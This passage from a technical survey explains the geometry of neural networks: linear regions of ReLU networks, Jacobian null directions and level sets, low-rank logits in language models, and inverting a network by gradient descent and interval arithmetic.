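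The proof does not guarantee that training keeps T small, and the experiments used small, fully connected networks. The bound can also be very large. If a network has more inputs than units, it becomes 2^N, as the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) also reports. A 96-unit network for MNIST has 784 inputs, so its bound is about 8 × 10²⁸. The low counts make it practical to list the regions on a line or a plane, but not all the regions in the input space of an image classifier.

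### OpenBox: the formula at one input

Explaining one prediction requires only the region containing that input. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBox, which finds this region and its formula from the network's weights.

The program runs the input through the network and records the activation pattern. It then multiplies out the weights, with the inactive units set to zero, to get A and c. Row k of A gives the weight of each input in the score for class k, and for an image classifier these weights can be displayed as an image. Stopping the same multiplication at each earlier layer gives every hidden unit's total as a linear function of the input. Each total must keep its sign for the pattern to stay the same, so each ReLU unit gives one inequality. Chu and colleagues allow two per unit because other piecewise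 linear activations have segments with two ends. Finally, the program drops inequalities whose boundaries do not touch the region.

For the input (0.2, 0.9), which lies in the top triangle, OpenBox would return the score formula for that region, x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the inequalities that bound the triangle, x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.

Chu and colleagues use *exact* to mean that the linear classifiers and their regions are together mathematically equivalent to the network. They compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input. On a network that distinguished coats from pullovers, OpenBox's predictions matched the network's for every image, while LIME's differed greatly.

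In the OpenBox paper, *consistent* means that similar inputs receive similar explanations. OpenBox guarantees this within a region, where all inputs share one formula, but not across a wall between regions. In the two-input example, the score barely changes between (0.6, 0.59), where it is 0.20, and (0.59, 0.6), where it is 0.19. Both explanations are exact, but the first gives x₂ no weight and the second gives it the same weight as x₁.

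Chu and colleagues measured consistency on 600 test images from each of two clothing tasks. For about half the images, OpenBox gave the image and its nearest neighbour identical weights. LIME's explanations for neighbouring images were less similar throughout, but the networks had only ten hidden units each, and regions are smaller in larger networks. On MNIST, Hanin and Rolnick found that the average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary was between 0.4/N and 1.5/N for a network of N units. If the same rule held for 1,000 units, the average distance would be at most 0.0015. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by a single brightness level moves an image by about 0.004, so an explanation that holds only inside such a region may not cover any other image file.

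The number of regions that contain data can still be small. The 8,000 training images of boots and bags fell into 78 regions, out of 1,024 possible patterns. Chu and colleagues also trained a network to tell coats from pullovers, constraining its weights to be non-negative and mostly near zero. One region held 7,874 of its 8,000 training images, so the network treated nearly all of them with the same linear classifier. The weights in that classifier highlighted recognisable parts such as a coat's collar. Without the constraint, the network had almost the same test accuracy, but its weights were cluttered, so its exact formulas, with 784 weights each, were hard to interpret.

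### SplineCam: every piece on a slice

OpenBox finds regions only where it has inputs to start from. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, described a way to find all the regions on a two-dimensional slice, including tiny ones that a grid of points would miss. It works as follows:

1. Choose a polygon on the slice, such as a square around one or more images.
2. Calculate the line along which each first-layer unit switches on or off. Find where the lines cross each other and the polygon's edges, then join neighbouring crossings. This produces something like a street map.
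3. Find the blocks on the street map. Start with an edge on the outer border and search for the shortest route between its ends that avoids the edge itself. The edge and the route enclose one region. Repeat from each edge on the route, using inner edges twice, once for the region on each side.
4. Within each region, the first layer is linear, so the second-layer units also switch along straight lines there. Calculate these lines and split the region as before.
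5. Continue through the remaining layers. In each final region of a two-class network, draw the line where the score is zero. Together, these segments form the decision boundary.

On the two-input example, step 2 draws the two diagonals and step 3 finds the four triangles. The network has only one hidden layer, so the program then goes directly to the zero lines. In the right triangle, the zero line is a vertical segment from (1/2, −1/2) to (1/2, 1/2). In the top triangle, it runs from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1), and in the bottom triangle, from (1/2, −1/2) to (0, −1). The left triangle has no zero line because its score is always −1. Only the vertical segment lies on the correct boundary.

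The method can handle large networks if the slice is small enough. For an untrained network with 8,002 inputs and one layer of 1,000 units, SplineCam took 134 seconds to find 132,569 regions. One thousand lines could divide a whole plane into up to 500,501 regions, but many of the crossings fell outside the chosen square. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, SplineCam took about seven minutes to find about 1,000 regions. Humayun and colleagues used a machine with eight large graphics processors. The time grew roughly in proportion to the area of the slice. They replaced the max-pooling steps in the VGG networks, which keep the largest value in each patch. They used averaging in place of the first step and strided convolutions, which apply a filter only at every few positions, in the deeper layers. The maps are therefore exact only for the altered networks.

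Since the boundary is exact, the program can also generate images that lie precisely on it. In one slice of a digit classifier's input space, some images on the boundary between 2 and 3 clearly looked like 3s, which suggests the boundary was in the wrong place.

Convolutional networks had many more regions than fully connected networks of similar size:

| Network | Data | Weights and biases | Regions on the slice |
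|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 44,860 | 318 |
| Convolutional | MNIST | 39,780 | 8,814 |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 44,860 | 1,364 |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | 39,780 | 28,222 |

Convolutional networks reuse their filters across the image, and each position has its own ReLU, so a small number of weights can create many boundaries between regions. The region counts are therefore weak evidence of which design is better, and each comes from a single slice. The number of regions also depends on the task. Humayun and colleagues trained two identical networks to represent the outlines of different shapes, and the one trained on the more intricate outline had far more regions.

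Humayun and colleagues also tested whether the orientation of the slice matters. They cut 20 randomly oriented squares around each of five training images and measured the regions of VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16. Average region size varied 13 to 30 times less between orientations than individual region sizes varied within a slice. They suggest that one slice may be enough to describe the neighbourhood of an image. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because an average over many regions always varies less than the regions themselves. It also covers only region size, and the classes that appear on a slice can depend heavily on its position, as the planes through real and shuffled images showed.

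### How the pieces move during training

The number of regions can fall as well as rise during training. On MNIST, Hanin and Rolnick saw it fall early and then recover. They speculated that networks learn general patterns first and fit individual examples later, but said this needed more work to confirm. Humayun and colleagues saw a similar sequence in fully connected networks, where regions first became larger and then slowly became smaller. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the regions around images mostly shrank from the start. After 100 passes through the data, they were smaller than the regions around random points.

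The decision boundary can change more abruptly. In a network trained to distinguish two kinds of cat, the boundary on the chosen slices hardly moved between training passes 50 and 100 but shifted suddenly between passes 100 and 150. On one slice it left the frame. After pass 200 it stayed roughly where it was.

More recent work studies *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes regions crowding around the training examples until the training error reaches zero. The regions then move away, which leaves the function smoother near those examples, and the overall complexity continues to fall. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) cites visualisations in which the regions move towards the decision boundary when grokking is caused by weight decay, a penalty on large weights.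 In its own experiments, many units became inactive and many weights approached zero between passes 10,000 and 17,000.

Given these results, region density alone does not yet show how well a network will perform on new data. Humayun and colleagues found that training VGG11 on altered copies of its images, a common way to improve accuracy on new data, produced more regions around test images, and they took the higher density as a sign of better generalisation. In grokking, however, generalisation improves while the density near the training data falls. The difference may partly reflect training time, since the CIFAR-10 networks stopped after 100 passes through the data and might not have reached the later phase.

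### Why counting the pieces is hard

Researchers do not even agree on what counts as one region. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, identified six definitions in common use. They applied them to a network with two inputs and six hidden units that computes the larger of −x₂ and min(0, −x₁):

| What counts as one region | Number of regions |
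|---|---|
| All inputs with the same activation pattern, even if they form only a line or a point | 7 |
| The same, but only if the inputs fill an area | 5 |
| One piece in the smallest possible division into convex linear pieces | 4 |
| A largest possible connected linear piece, without its edges | 3 |
| The same, with its edges | 3 |
| All inputs with the same linear formula, connected or not | 3 |

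The first two definitions depend on how the network is built, so two networks that compute the same function can have different counts. The other four depend only on the function. For the two-input example, all six definitions give four regions, but in general the count can only stay the same or fall from one row of the table to the next. Stargalla and colleagues traced several small errors in earlier papers to confusion between definitions.

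They also proved that counting regions is hard under every definition. Even with one hidden layer, an exact count is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, a problem with no known efficient method. With two hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard under the last four definitions. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also yield efficient methods for many other problems that researchers believe have none.

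The proof turns a logical formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere if the formula has no solution, but rises above zero near any solution. Determining whether the network has a second region therefore determines whether the formula has a solution. The same construction shows that checking whether two networks compute the same function is hard.

Approximating the number of linear pieces is also hard. For networks with n inputs and three or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to guarantee an estimate within a factor smaller than 2ⁿ + 1. For MNIST, which has 784 inputs, that factor has 237 digits.

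These results concern the worst case, and their proofs use artificial networks. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that the regions of trained networks may be easier to count because there tend to be fewer of them. OpenBox and SplineCam remain usable because neither tries to cover the whole input space.

### Smooth activations

Both methods require activations made of straight segments. Many newer networks, including many language models, instead use smooth activations such as GELU, which is

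GELU(t) = t · Φ(t),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal random number is less than t. GELU resembles ReLU with a rounded corner. Its slope changes continuously, so a network of GELU units generally has no region, however small, on which it is exactly linear. Transformers, the usual design for language models, have a further difficulty. Their attention layers multiply together quantities that all depend on the input, so they are not piecewise linear even with ReLU units.

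Chu and colleagues left smooth activations for future work. Humayun and colleagues trained a network that would normally use sines and cosines, but first replaced each wave with five straight segments per cycle. This had a negligible effect on performance, and the resulting map was exact for the network they trained. Replacing GELU in an already trained network would give an exact map of a slightly different network, and a separate calculation would be needed to bound the difference between the two. Using more segments would reduce this difference but make the map larger. Hanin and Rolnick's formula for random networks implies that ten times as many breakpoints per unit gives about ten times as many regions along a line and about a hundred times as many on a plane.

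## The output manifold and the input changes the network ignores

Very close to any one input, a smooth network behaves almost like a linear function, although it has no exactly linear pieces. The Jacobian at that input describes this linear function, and so shows which small input changes alter the output and which the network ignores.

### Counting the ignored directions

For a network with n inputs and m outputs, the Jacobian J at an input x, the table of rates at which the outputs change with the inputs, has m rows and n columns. For a small change v to the input,

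f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + Jv.

In a smooth network, the error shrinks roughly as the square of the length of v. A change with Jv = 0 follows a *null direction*, which means that it leaves the output unchanged to first order. The *nullity* of J is the number of independent null directions, and the rank–nullity theorem of linear algebra ties it to the rank:

rank of J + nullity of J = n.

If the network's Jacobian has the same rank at all inputs near x, that rank equals the dimension of the output manifold there, and the nullity equals the dimension of the level set through x.

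A classifier of 28 by 28 pixel digits has 784 inputs and ten logits. The rank of the logits' Jacobian is at most ten, so every image has at least 774 null directions. The ten probabilities sum to one, so they have at most nine free dimensions and at least 775 null directions. The extra direction raises all ten logits equally, a change that softmax cancels out. These minimums depend only on the numbers of inputs and outputs, so they also hold for an untrained network, but training determines which directions are null.

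The two-input example has one output, so its Jacobian is a single row, the gradient of the score:

| Triangle | Gradient | Null directions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | (2, 0) | (0, 1): change only x₂ |
| Top | (1, 1) | (1, −1): raise x₁ and lower x₂ equally |
| Bottom | (1, −1) | (1, 1): raise both equally |
| Left | (0, 0) | every direction |

The level set for the score 0.1 passes through the misclassified point (0.2, 0.9). It runs diagonally through the top triangle to (0.55, 0.55), straight down the right triangle to (0.55, −0.55), and diagonally out through the bottom triangle. The network therefore gives (0.2, 0.9), which belongs to class 0, the same score as (0.55, 0), which belongs to class 1.

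The gradient is zero throughout the left triangle, so the level set for −1 is the whole triangle, a quarter of the square's area. Every other level set is a line or a single point.

### The pullback metric

The Jacobian also gives the size of the effect of each input change. Let G be a table that defines how to measure distance between outputs, and let Jᵀ be J with its rows and columns swapped. The *pullback metric* is

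JᵀGJ,

and a small input change v moves the output by a distance whose square is vᵀ(JᵀGJ)v. With ordinary distance, G has no effect and the metric is simply JᵀJ. In the top triangle, JᵀJ has a 1 in all four places. A step of (0.1, 0.1) gives 0.04, so the score changes by 0.2. A step of (0.1, −0.1) gives zero.

Benfenati and Marta (2022) show in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* that two different inputs can be at distance zero when the metric has null directions, which is impossible under an ordinary metric. This happens when a path made of null directions joins the inputs, and the network then gives both the same output. Benfenati and Marta call a set of such inputs an equivalence class. Each class is one connected piece of a level set, so two inputs with the same output can belong to different classes if no such path joins them.

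The metric can also show where a network is most sensitive. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, trained a network with three hidden units to separate the upper half of a circle from the lower half. They measured how far the hidden units' values moved for a small step around the circle. In the trained network, but not the untrained one, the movement was largest near the two points where the class changes. They also studied recurrent networks, which process an input over time, on a task where the context determines which information matters. The differences due to irrelevant information shrank over time.

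### Following a level set

The null directions at one input describe only its immediate surroundings. To go further, a program has to take a small step, recalculate the directions and step again. Benfenati and Marta (2021), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II*, describe such a method for networks with one more input than outputs, where each level set is normally a curve:

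1. Calculate J at the current input and form JᵀGJ.
2. Find the eigenvectors of this table, which are perpendicular directions in input space, and their eigenvalues, which measure how strongly a step in each direction affects the output.
3. Take the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is zero. Reverse it if it points back along the path, since software may return either sign.
4. Move a distance δ in that direction.
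5. Repeat until the path reaches the edge of the permitted inputs, or move the point back inside and continue.

A companion method follows a direction with a non-zero eigenvalue, which changes the output. A program that alternates between the two methods can find inputs whose outputs lie in a chosen range, but it is not guaranteed to find them all.

Benfenati and Marta tested the tracing on a network trained to compute exp(x² + y² − 2), whose level sets are circles. They started at (0.25, 0.25) and took 1.5 million steps of length 0.000002. The path closed into a near-perfect circle, and the output stayed within one millionth of 0.154072. With steps of length 0.05, the path followed the circle only briefly before drifting away.

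For the exact function, the drift follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Each step of length δ along the tangent of a circle lands slightly outside it and adds δ² to the squared radius, which starts at 0.125. At δ = 0.05, 44 steps cover about the length of the original circle and raise the squared radius to 0.235, so the radius grows from 0.35 to 0.48. At δ = 0.000002, 1.5 million steps add only 0.000006 to the squared radius. For a path of a given length, the total drift is proportional to the step size, so cutting the drift to a tenth takes ten times as many steps.

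A traced path can be accurate for the network and still differ from the correct answer. When Benfenati and Marta traced a poorly trained version of the same network, they got an egg-shaped curve. The output was constant along the curve, and smaller steps gave the same result, so the tracing was accurate and the egg shape showed how the network's function differed from the intended one.

Another problem appeared when they tested a classifier that decides whether a point lies above the curve y = sin(x). They traced the inputs to which the network gave the upper class a probability of at least 90%, but the search missed a large area in the upper part of the permitted rectangle. Level curves ran through that area, but the search could reach them only by going outside the rectangle. Extending the search from y = 1 to y = 1.5 filled the gap. With hundreds of inputs, nobody could spot such a gap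 in a plot.

The count of null directions is uncertain in practice because computers round their results. An eigenvalue that should be zero may come out as a tiny positive or negative number, so the program needs a threshold below which it treats eigenvalues as zero. Softmax makes this threshold harder to choose. Suppose a network gives one class a probability of 0.998 and another class nearly all the rest, and that some direction changes the difference between their logits by 1 per unit of distance. The two probabilities then change at a rate of only about 0.002, and squaring and adding these rates gives 0.000008. With a threshold of 0.00001, the program would treat the direction as null even though it clearly affects the logits. The measured rank can therefore fall far below nine where the network is confident. Using logits instead of probabilities avoids this error.

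### ReLU networks and random walks

With hundreds of null directions, a program can no longer follow a single curve. Benfenati and Marta (2024), in *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, first considered building a grid on the level set by stepping both ways along every null direction. For a digit classifier with 774 null directions, ten rounds would produce 2⁷⁷⁴⁰ points, a number with 2,330 digits. They instead used a random walk, which combines the null directions at random to choose each step. (Their network ends in softmax, so the rule in their earlier paper gives 775 directions.)

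Benfenati and Marta also extended the theory to ReLU networks, in which the number of null directions can differ from one linear region to the next, as it does between the left triangle and the others. The pullback metric is constant within a region and usually jumps at the boundary between regions, so the program compares the metric before and after each step and stops if any entry changes too much. For a 784-pixel image, this means checking 614,656 entries per step, and they suggest skipping the check when there are many inputs.

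Stopping at a wall can also miss part of a level set. Benfenati and Marta argue that an equivalence class cannot cross a wall. This is true of the list of values that a single ReLU layer produces, but later layers can give different lists the same final output. In the two-input example, the level set for 0.1 crosses two walls, and a walk that stopped at the first would find only one of its three segments.

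On MNIST, they used a convolutional network with 98% accuracy and walked 1,000 steps from an image of a 0 and from an image of a 5. The network classified the images along the first walk as 0 with 99.78% probability and those along the second as 5 with 99.64% probability. They then started from a 4 and followed directions that do affect the output. The probability of 4 fell from 99.7% to about 30%, and the network classified the final image as a 9, which it somewhat resembled.

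### From a goose to a terrier

A random walk may stay close to its starting image, so it is a poor measure of how far a level set extends. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) steered the walk towards a target instead. Starting from a photograph of a goose, they tried to reach a photograph of a Scottish terrier without reducing the network's confidence in "goose".

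If x is the current image, t is the target and g is the gradient of the loss for "goose", the direct route is t − x. The program removes the part of it that would change the confidence:

w = (t − x) − g · [g·(t − x)] / ‖g‖².

The program moves a fraction of the way along w, then takes a small step that raises the confidence to counter the drift. It stops if the confidence falls too far below its starting value. The method keeps only one probability nearly constant and lets the other 999 vary, so it has more freedom than a method that holds the whole output fixed.

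Balasubramanian and colleagues paired each of about 1,000 source images with five targets. The source images came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and DeiT-S, a vision transformer. They also tested versions with adversarial training, which trains a network to classify slightly altered images correctly. Pixel values in the table run from 0 to 1.

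| Network | Confidence in source image | Mean confidence on straight lines | Mean confidence over triangles | Typical pixel difference from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.008 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.029 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.011 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.046 |

For the normally trained ResNet-50, the final images typically differed from their targets by about two of the 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to see. The network still gave the label "goose" to an image that looked exactly like a terrier.

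Ordinary adversarial examples can also make a network classify a terrier as a goose. The new finding was that the network's confidence in the source class stayed high along the whole straight line between each source image and the final image of its walk. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested this by blending the two images. When they did the same with ordinary adversarial examples, the confidence typically fell to almost zero partway.

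They describe the high-confidence set as star-shaped, with the source image at the centre and a limb reaching towards each target. Each triangle in the table has the source image at one corner and final images at the other two. For the normally trained ResNet-50, mean confidence fell to 0.56 inside these triangles, so much of the space between the limbs lay outside the set. They suggest the set may have as many limbs as there are images in other classes, but they tried only five targets per source.

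Adversarial training had mixed effects. In ResNet-50, the share of each triangle where confidence was no more than 0.1 below that of the source image rose from 51% to 79%. The network had learned to resist small changes, but it also ignored large ones over a wider area. In DeiT-S, the share fell from 67% to 43%, and the final images contained visible traces of the source.

### Which features the network uses

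Far fewer directions change the output than leave it constant, so the ones that change it may be easier to interpret. *Feature Gradient Flow for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Garneau and Fletcher, 2022) describes the two kinds together as a *fibred manifold*. For a classifier with d inputs and K classes, the Jacobian of the probabilities has rank at most K − 1. Near any input where the rank reaches this maximum, there is a curved coordinate system in which the output changes along K − 1 "section" coordinates. The output stays constant along the other d − K + 1 "fibre" coordinates, so the fibres are pieces of level sets.

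With two classes there is only one section coordinate, and it follows the gradient. Jin and colleagues compared this gradient with the gradients of features that doctors can understand. For one feature g, the score at an input is the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients:

S = (∇f · ∇g)² / (‖∇f‖² ‖∇g‖²).

For several features, S is the share of the classifier's squared gradient that a combination of the features' gradients can reproduce. S is 1 if they account for the whole gradient and 0 if they account for none of it.

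They applied the method to a network that predicts from CT scans whether a head or neck cancer will spread to distant parts of the body. The data came from 298 patients, 40 of whom had cancers that spread. Each scan had 512 by 512 pixels, or 262,144 inputs, so the fibres had 262,143 dimensions. The three features were the tumour's overall brightness, its extent and its elongation.

Tumour extent scored 0.038, elongation 0.013 and brightness 0.0008. Together they accounted for 12% of the squared gradient, or 14% when Jin and colleagues measured along the gradient path from each scan to the decision boundary. A feature made of random noise scored 0.0000036, about the score expected by chance in 262,144 dimensions.

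Noise is an easy baseline to beat, because the gradients of many simple image features vary smoothly and may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to cancer. The three features also left 88% of the squared gradient unexplained. Jin and colleagues then rewarded the network during training for aligning its gradient with the features. The combined score rose to 16%, and balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 68.8%, compared with 68.1% before. The brightness score improved, but the scores for extent and elongation fell. With accuracy this low and only 89 test patients, the experiment is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about which features predict the spread of cancer.

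### Gradients and realistic images

Most small changes to a photograph add something like static and don't produce another plausible photograph. Researchers often assume that realistic images lie near a *data manifold*, a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Small changes in the directions along this surface, its tangent space, keep an image realistic.

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a classifier's gradient lies in these directions. Nobody knows the true data manifold of photographs or handwriting, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, and used the rebuilding half to generate images of digits, each from ten numbers. The generated images had 1,024 pixels each but lay on a known ten-dimensional surface.

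They divided the length of the gradient's component in the tangent space by the length of the whole gradient. A random direction would score about √(10/1024), or 0.1. An ordinary network scored 0.31 and an adversarially trained one 0.68. Squaring these scores gives the same kind of measure that Jin and colleagues used. About 10% of the ordinary network's squared gradient length lay along the data manifold, and 46% of the adversarially trained network's. Both networks were therefore also sensitive to changes that produce unrealistic images.

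Alignment started at chance, rose quickly early in training and then declined as the ordinary network fitted its labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the decline. Bordt and colleagues also proved that high accuracy doesn't guarantee alignment. They constructed a problem in which a classifier makes no test errors, yet its gradient lies in the tangent space for more than 49% of inputs and at right angles to it for more than 49%.

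People found the part of a gradient inside the tangent space easier to interpret. In 600 comparisons, participants chose it as the more structured picture 580 times and never chose the part at right angles to that space. However, a random direction in the tangent space also looks structured despite having nothing to do with the network, so a clear picture may still be a poor explanation.

The same geometry limits how well level sets can be traced. For these 1,024-pixel digits and ten classes, at least 1,015 directions leave the probabilities unchanged. Only ten directions keep a digit realistic, and the probabilities can change along as many as nine of them, so the rank–nullity theorem guarantees only one direction that keeps the digit realistic and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A random walk through the null directions will almost certainly drift into static. Keeping pixel values within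 the permitted range doesn't prevent this, because static can also have values in that range.

A program could instead trace level sets in the space of the ten numbers from which the autoencoder generates digits. Every step would then produce an image like those the autoencoder learned to make, but the map would omit any realistic images it cannot generate.

### The outputs of a language model

A language model predicts the next token, a word or word fragment, so it is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. Image classifiers usually have many more inputs than classes, so the number of classes limits the rank. In a language model, the last hidden layer usually limits the rank.

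Let h be the list of d numbers in this layer, where d is the hidden width, and let V be the size of the vocabulary. The model calculates its logits as

z = Wh,

where W is a table with V rows and d columns. Every list of logits is a combination of the d columns of W. As *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) states in a theorem, the logits therefore lie in a subspace of dimension at most d, whatever the prompt. With a hidden width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, they fill at most 4,096 of 100,000 dimensions. No prompt can move them in the other 95,904.

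Softmax maps this flat subspace to a curved surface of probabilities without adding dimensions. Taking logarithms nearly flattens the surface again, because each log-probability is a logit minus a constant shared by all tokens. Subtracting that constant adds at most one direction, so the log-probabilities span at most d + 1 dimensions, as *Sigsoftmax* (2018) proves.

For example, suppose the hidden width is 1 and there are three tokens, for which W has the entries 1, 0 and −1. The logits are then h, 0 and −h. The first token has the largest logit when h is positive, and the third when h is negative. The second ties with the others at h = 0 but never has the largest logit alone. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) studies such tokens in larger models and rarely finds them.

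Two dimensions are enough to avoid the problem. If the rows of W are equally spaced points on a circle, a hidden list h that points towards one token's row gives that token the largest logit, and making h longer brings its probability as close to 1 as desired. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that with a hidden width of at least 2, a model can give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision, however large the vocabulary. The limit still restricts the other probabilities. On the circle, the second most likely token is always a neighbour of the most likely one, even when a token on the opposite side should be second.

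*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) states that a model of width d must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context if the table of true log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token, has rank greater than d + 1. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) tests the practical effect of this limit by retraining only the output tables of several trained models, with the rank restricted. Performance became noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. Models much wider than 1,000 probably lose little from this limit.

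These limits apply to a single next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for similar structure across longer stretches of text. They built a table with one row for each beginning of a text and one column for each pair of a continuation and a possible next token. Each entry is that token's logit after the beginning and the continuation, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. They used up to 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations, usually keeping the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation. The hidden width limits the rank only within each continuation's own columns, so with this many continuations it doesn't usefully limit the rank of the whole table.

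No table was exactly low-rank, but the i-th singular value, which measures how much the i-th component contributes, was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α about 0.536 for OLMo-7b, an open language model. When α is above 1/2, a fixed number of components can approximate a table of any size to a given relative accuracy, whereas below 1/2 the number needed grows with the table. An untrained version of the smaller OLMo-1b had an α of 0.374, so the structure appears to come from training.

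The fixed number may still be enormous when α is only slightly above 1/2. If the formula with α = 0.536 held exactly for an unlimited table, reducing the squared error to a tenth of the table's total squared size would take more than ten trillion components. Golowich and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities that the full and simplified tables produce. The difference shrank steadily as the number of components rose from 5 to 500, at a similar rate for tables of different sizes.

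A more direct test used the relationships between rows. If a table has approximately low rank, a weighted sum of other rows can approximate the row for a given prompt. Golowich and colleagues found such weights for 50 prompts, then generated 15-token continuations by combining the model's logits for the other prompts. The resulting probabilities were closer to the model's own than those from an earlier training checkpoint, even when the other prompts were random tokens. However, to calculate the weights, they needed the model's logits for the original prompt followed by many sample continuations.

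Golowich and colleagues proved that if a model's tables all have rank at most d, a much simpler model gives identical probabilities. The simpler model summarises all the text so far in d numbers, multiplies them by a fixed table for each new token, and applies another table and softmax to predict the next one. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) builds on this result. The tables of real language models are only approximately low-rank, so a simple model of this kind would approximate their outputs, and small errors could build up over a long text.

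## Finding every input that leads to a chosen output

A path along a level set may never reach other pieces of the same set, and random sampling can miss small pieces. To find every input that produces a chosen output, such as all the images a network would label "stop sign", a program has to analyze whole regions of input space at once. This kind of analysis can also prove that an output never occurs, which a search for examples cannot do.

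### One input by gradient descent

Finding a single matching input takes far less work. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, start from some input x and change it step by step until the output is close to a chosen target t. The weights stay fixed, and each step reduces the squared error:

x ← x − η∇‖f(x) − t‖²,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input and η sets the step size. Researchers call this *network inversion*. Linden and Kindermann note that the result is not unique and depends on the starting point.

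In the two-input example, suppose the target score is 0.1. With small steps, three starting points give three different results:

| Start | End | Score at the end | Correct class at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | (0.55, 0) | 0.1 | 1 |
| (0, 0.6) | (0.25, 0.85) | 0.1 | 0 |
| (−0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | −1 | 0 |

The search from (−0.5, 0) never moves, because the gradient is zero throughout the left triangle. The search from (0, 0.6) reaches the target but ends at an input that the network misclassifies. Many inputs score 0.1, so a failed search is not evidence that no input produces the target. Repeating the search from other starting points finds more matching inputs but never shows that all of them have been found.

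### Enclosing the inputs in boxes

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Its rules include:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd
- ReLU([a, b]) = [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)]

If a program replaces each input with a range and evaluates the network's formula using the rules of interval arithmetic, the final range contains the output for every combination of inputs from those ranges. It may also contain values that the network never produces for those inputs.

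In 1993 Jaulin and Walter used this property in a search named SIVIA, short for "set inversion via interval analysis". Adam and Likas (2022), in *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance*, describe how it works:

1. Choose a target set of outputs and a box of inputs to search.
2. Use interval arithmetic to bound the output over the box.
3. Accept the box if the whole range lies in the target set. Reject it if none of the range does.
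4. Otherwise, cut the box in half and return to step 2 with each half.
5. Leave a box undecided once it is narrower than a chosen limit ε.

The accepted boxes lie entirely inside the preimage, and the accepted and undecided boxes together contain all of it.

For the two-input example, let the target be class 1, which means a positive score. Take the box with x₁ in [0.6, 1] and x₂ in [−0.2, 0.2]. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ then lie in [0.4, 1.2], and ReLU leaves these ranges unchanged. The bound on the score is

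[0.4, 1.2] + [0.4, 1.2] − 1 = [−0.2, 1.4].

This includes both positive and negative scores, so the program cuts the box at x₁ = 0.8. The right half has a range of [0.2, 1.4], and the program accepts it. The left half has a range of [−0.2, 1] and needs more cuts.

In fact, the network assigns class 1 to every input in the original box. The box lies in the right triangle, where z = 2x₁ − 1, so the true range is [0.2, 1]. Interval arithmetic treats x₂ as if it could differ between the two terms. A score of −0.2 would require x₂ to be −0.2 in one term and 0.2 in the other.

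For boxes in the right triangle, this error reduces the lower bound by exactly the width of the x₂ interval. Cutting the left half into four strips, each 0.1 wide in x₂, raises the lower bound to 0.1, so the program can accept all four. Larger networks use each input in many units and combine the results again at every layer, so their bounds can be much looser.

Some boxes stay undecided however small they get, because the decision boundary runs through them. With two inputs, halving ε roughly doubles the number of boxes needed to cover the boundary. With ten inputs, the boundary has nine dimensions, so halving ε multiplies that number by about 2⁹, or 512.

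### One feature at a time

Adam and colleagues had earlier used SIVIA to map all the inputs for which a trained network gives a valid answer. Adam and Likas call the computation this requires "intolerable" at around ten inputs. So they keep the search one-dimensional, however many features there are, by fixing all but one feature of an example and searching that feature's range for values that keep the output in a chosen interval.

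They turn the result into a relevance score for the feature:

R = 1 − (total length of the accepted values) / (length of the feature's range).

A score R near 1 means that only a few values of the feature would preserve the prediction, while a score of 0 normally means that any value would. If the program accepts no interval, it sets R to 1 when some intervals remain undecided and to 0 when it has rejected the whole range. A feature's score can therefore fall from highest to lowest when its last few suitable values disappear.

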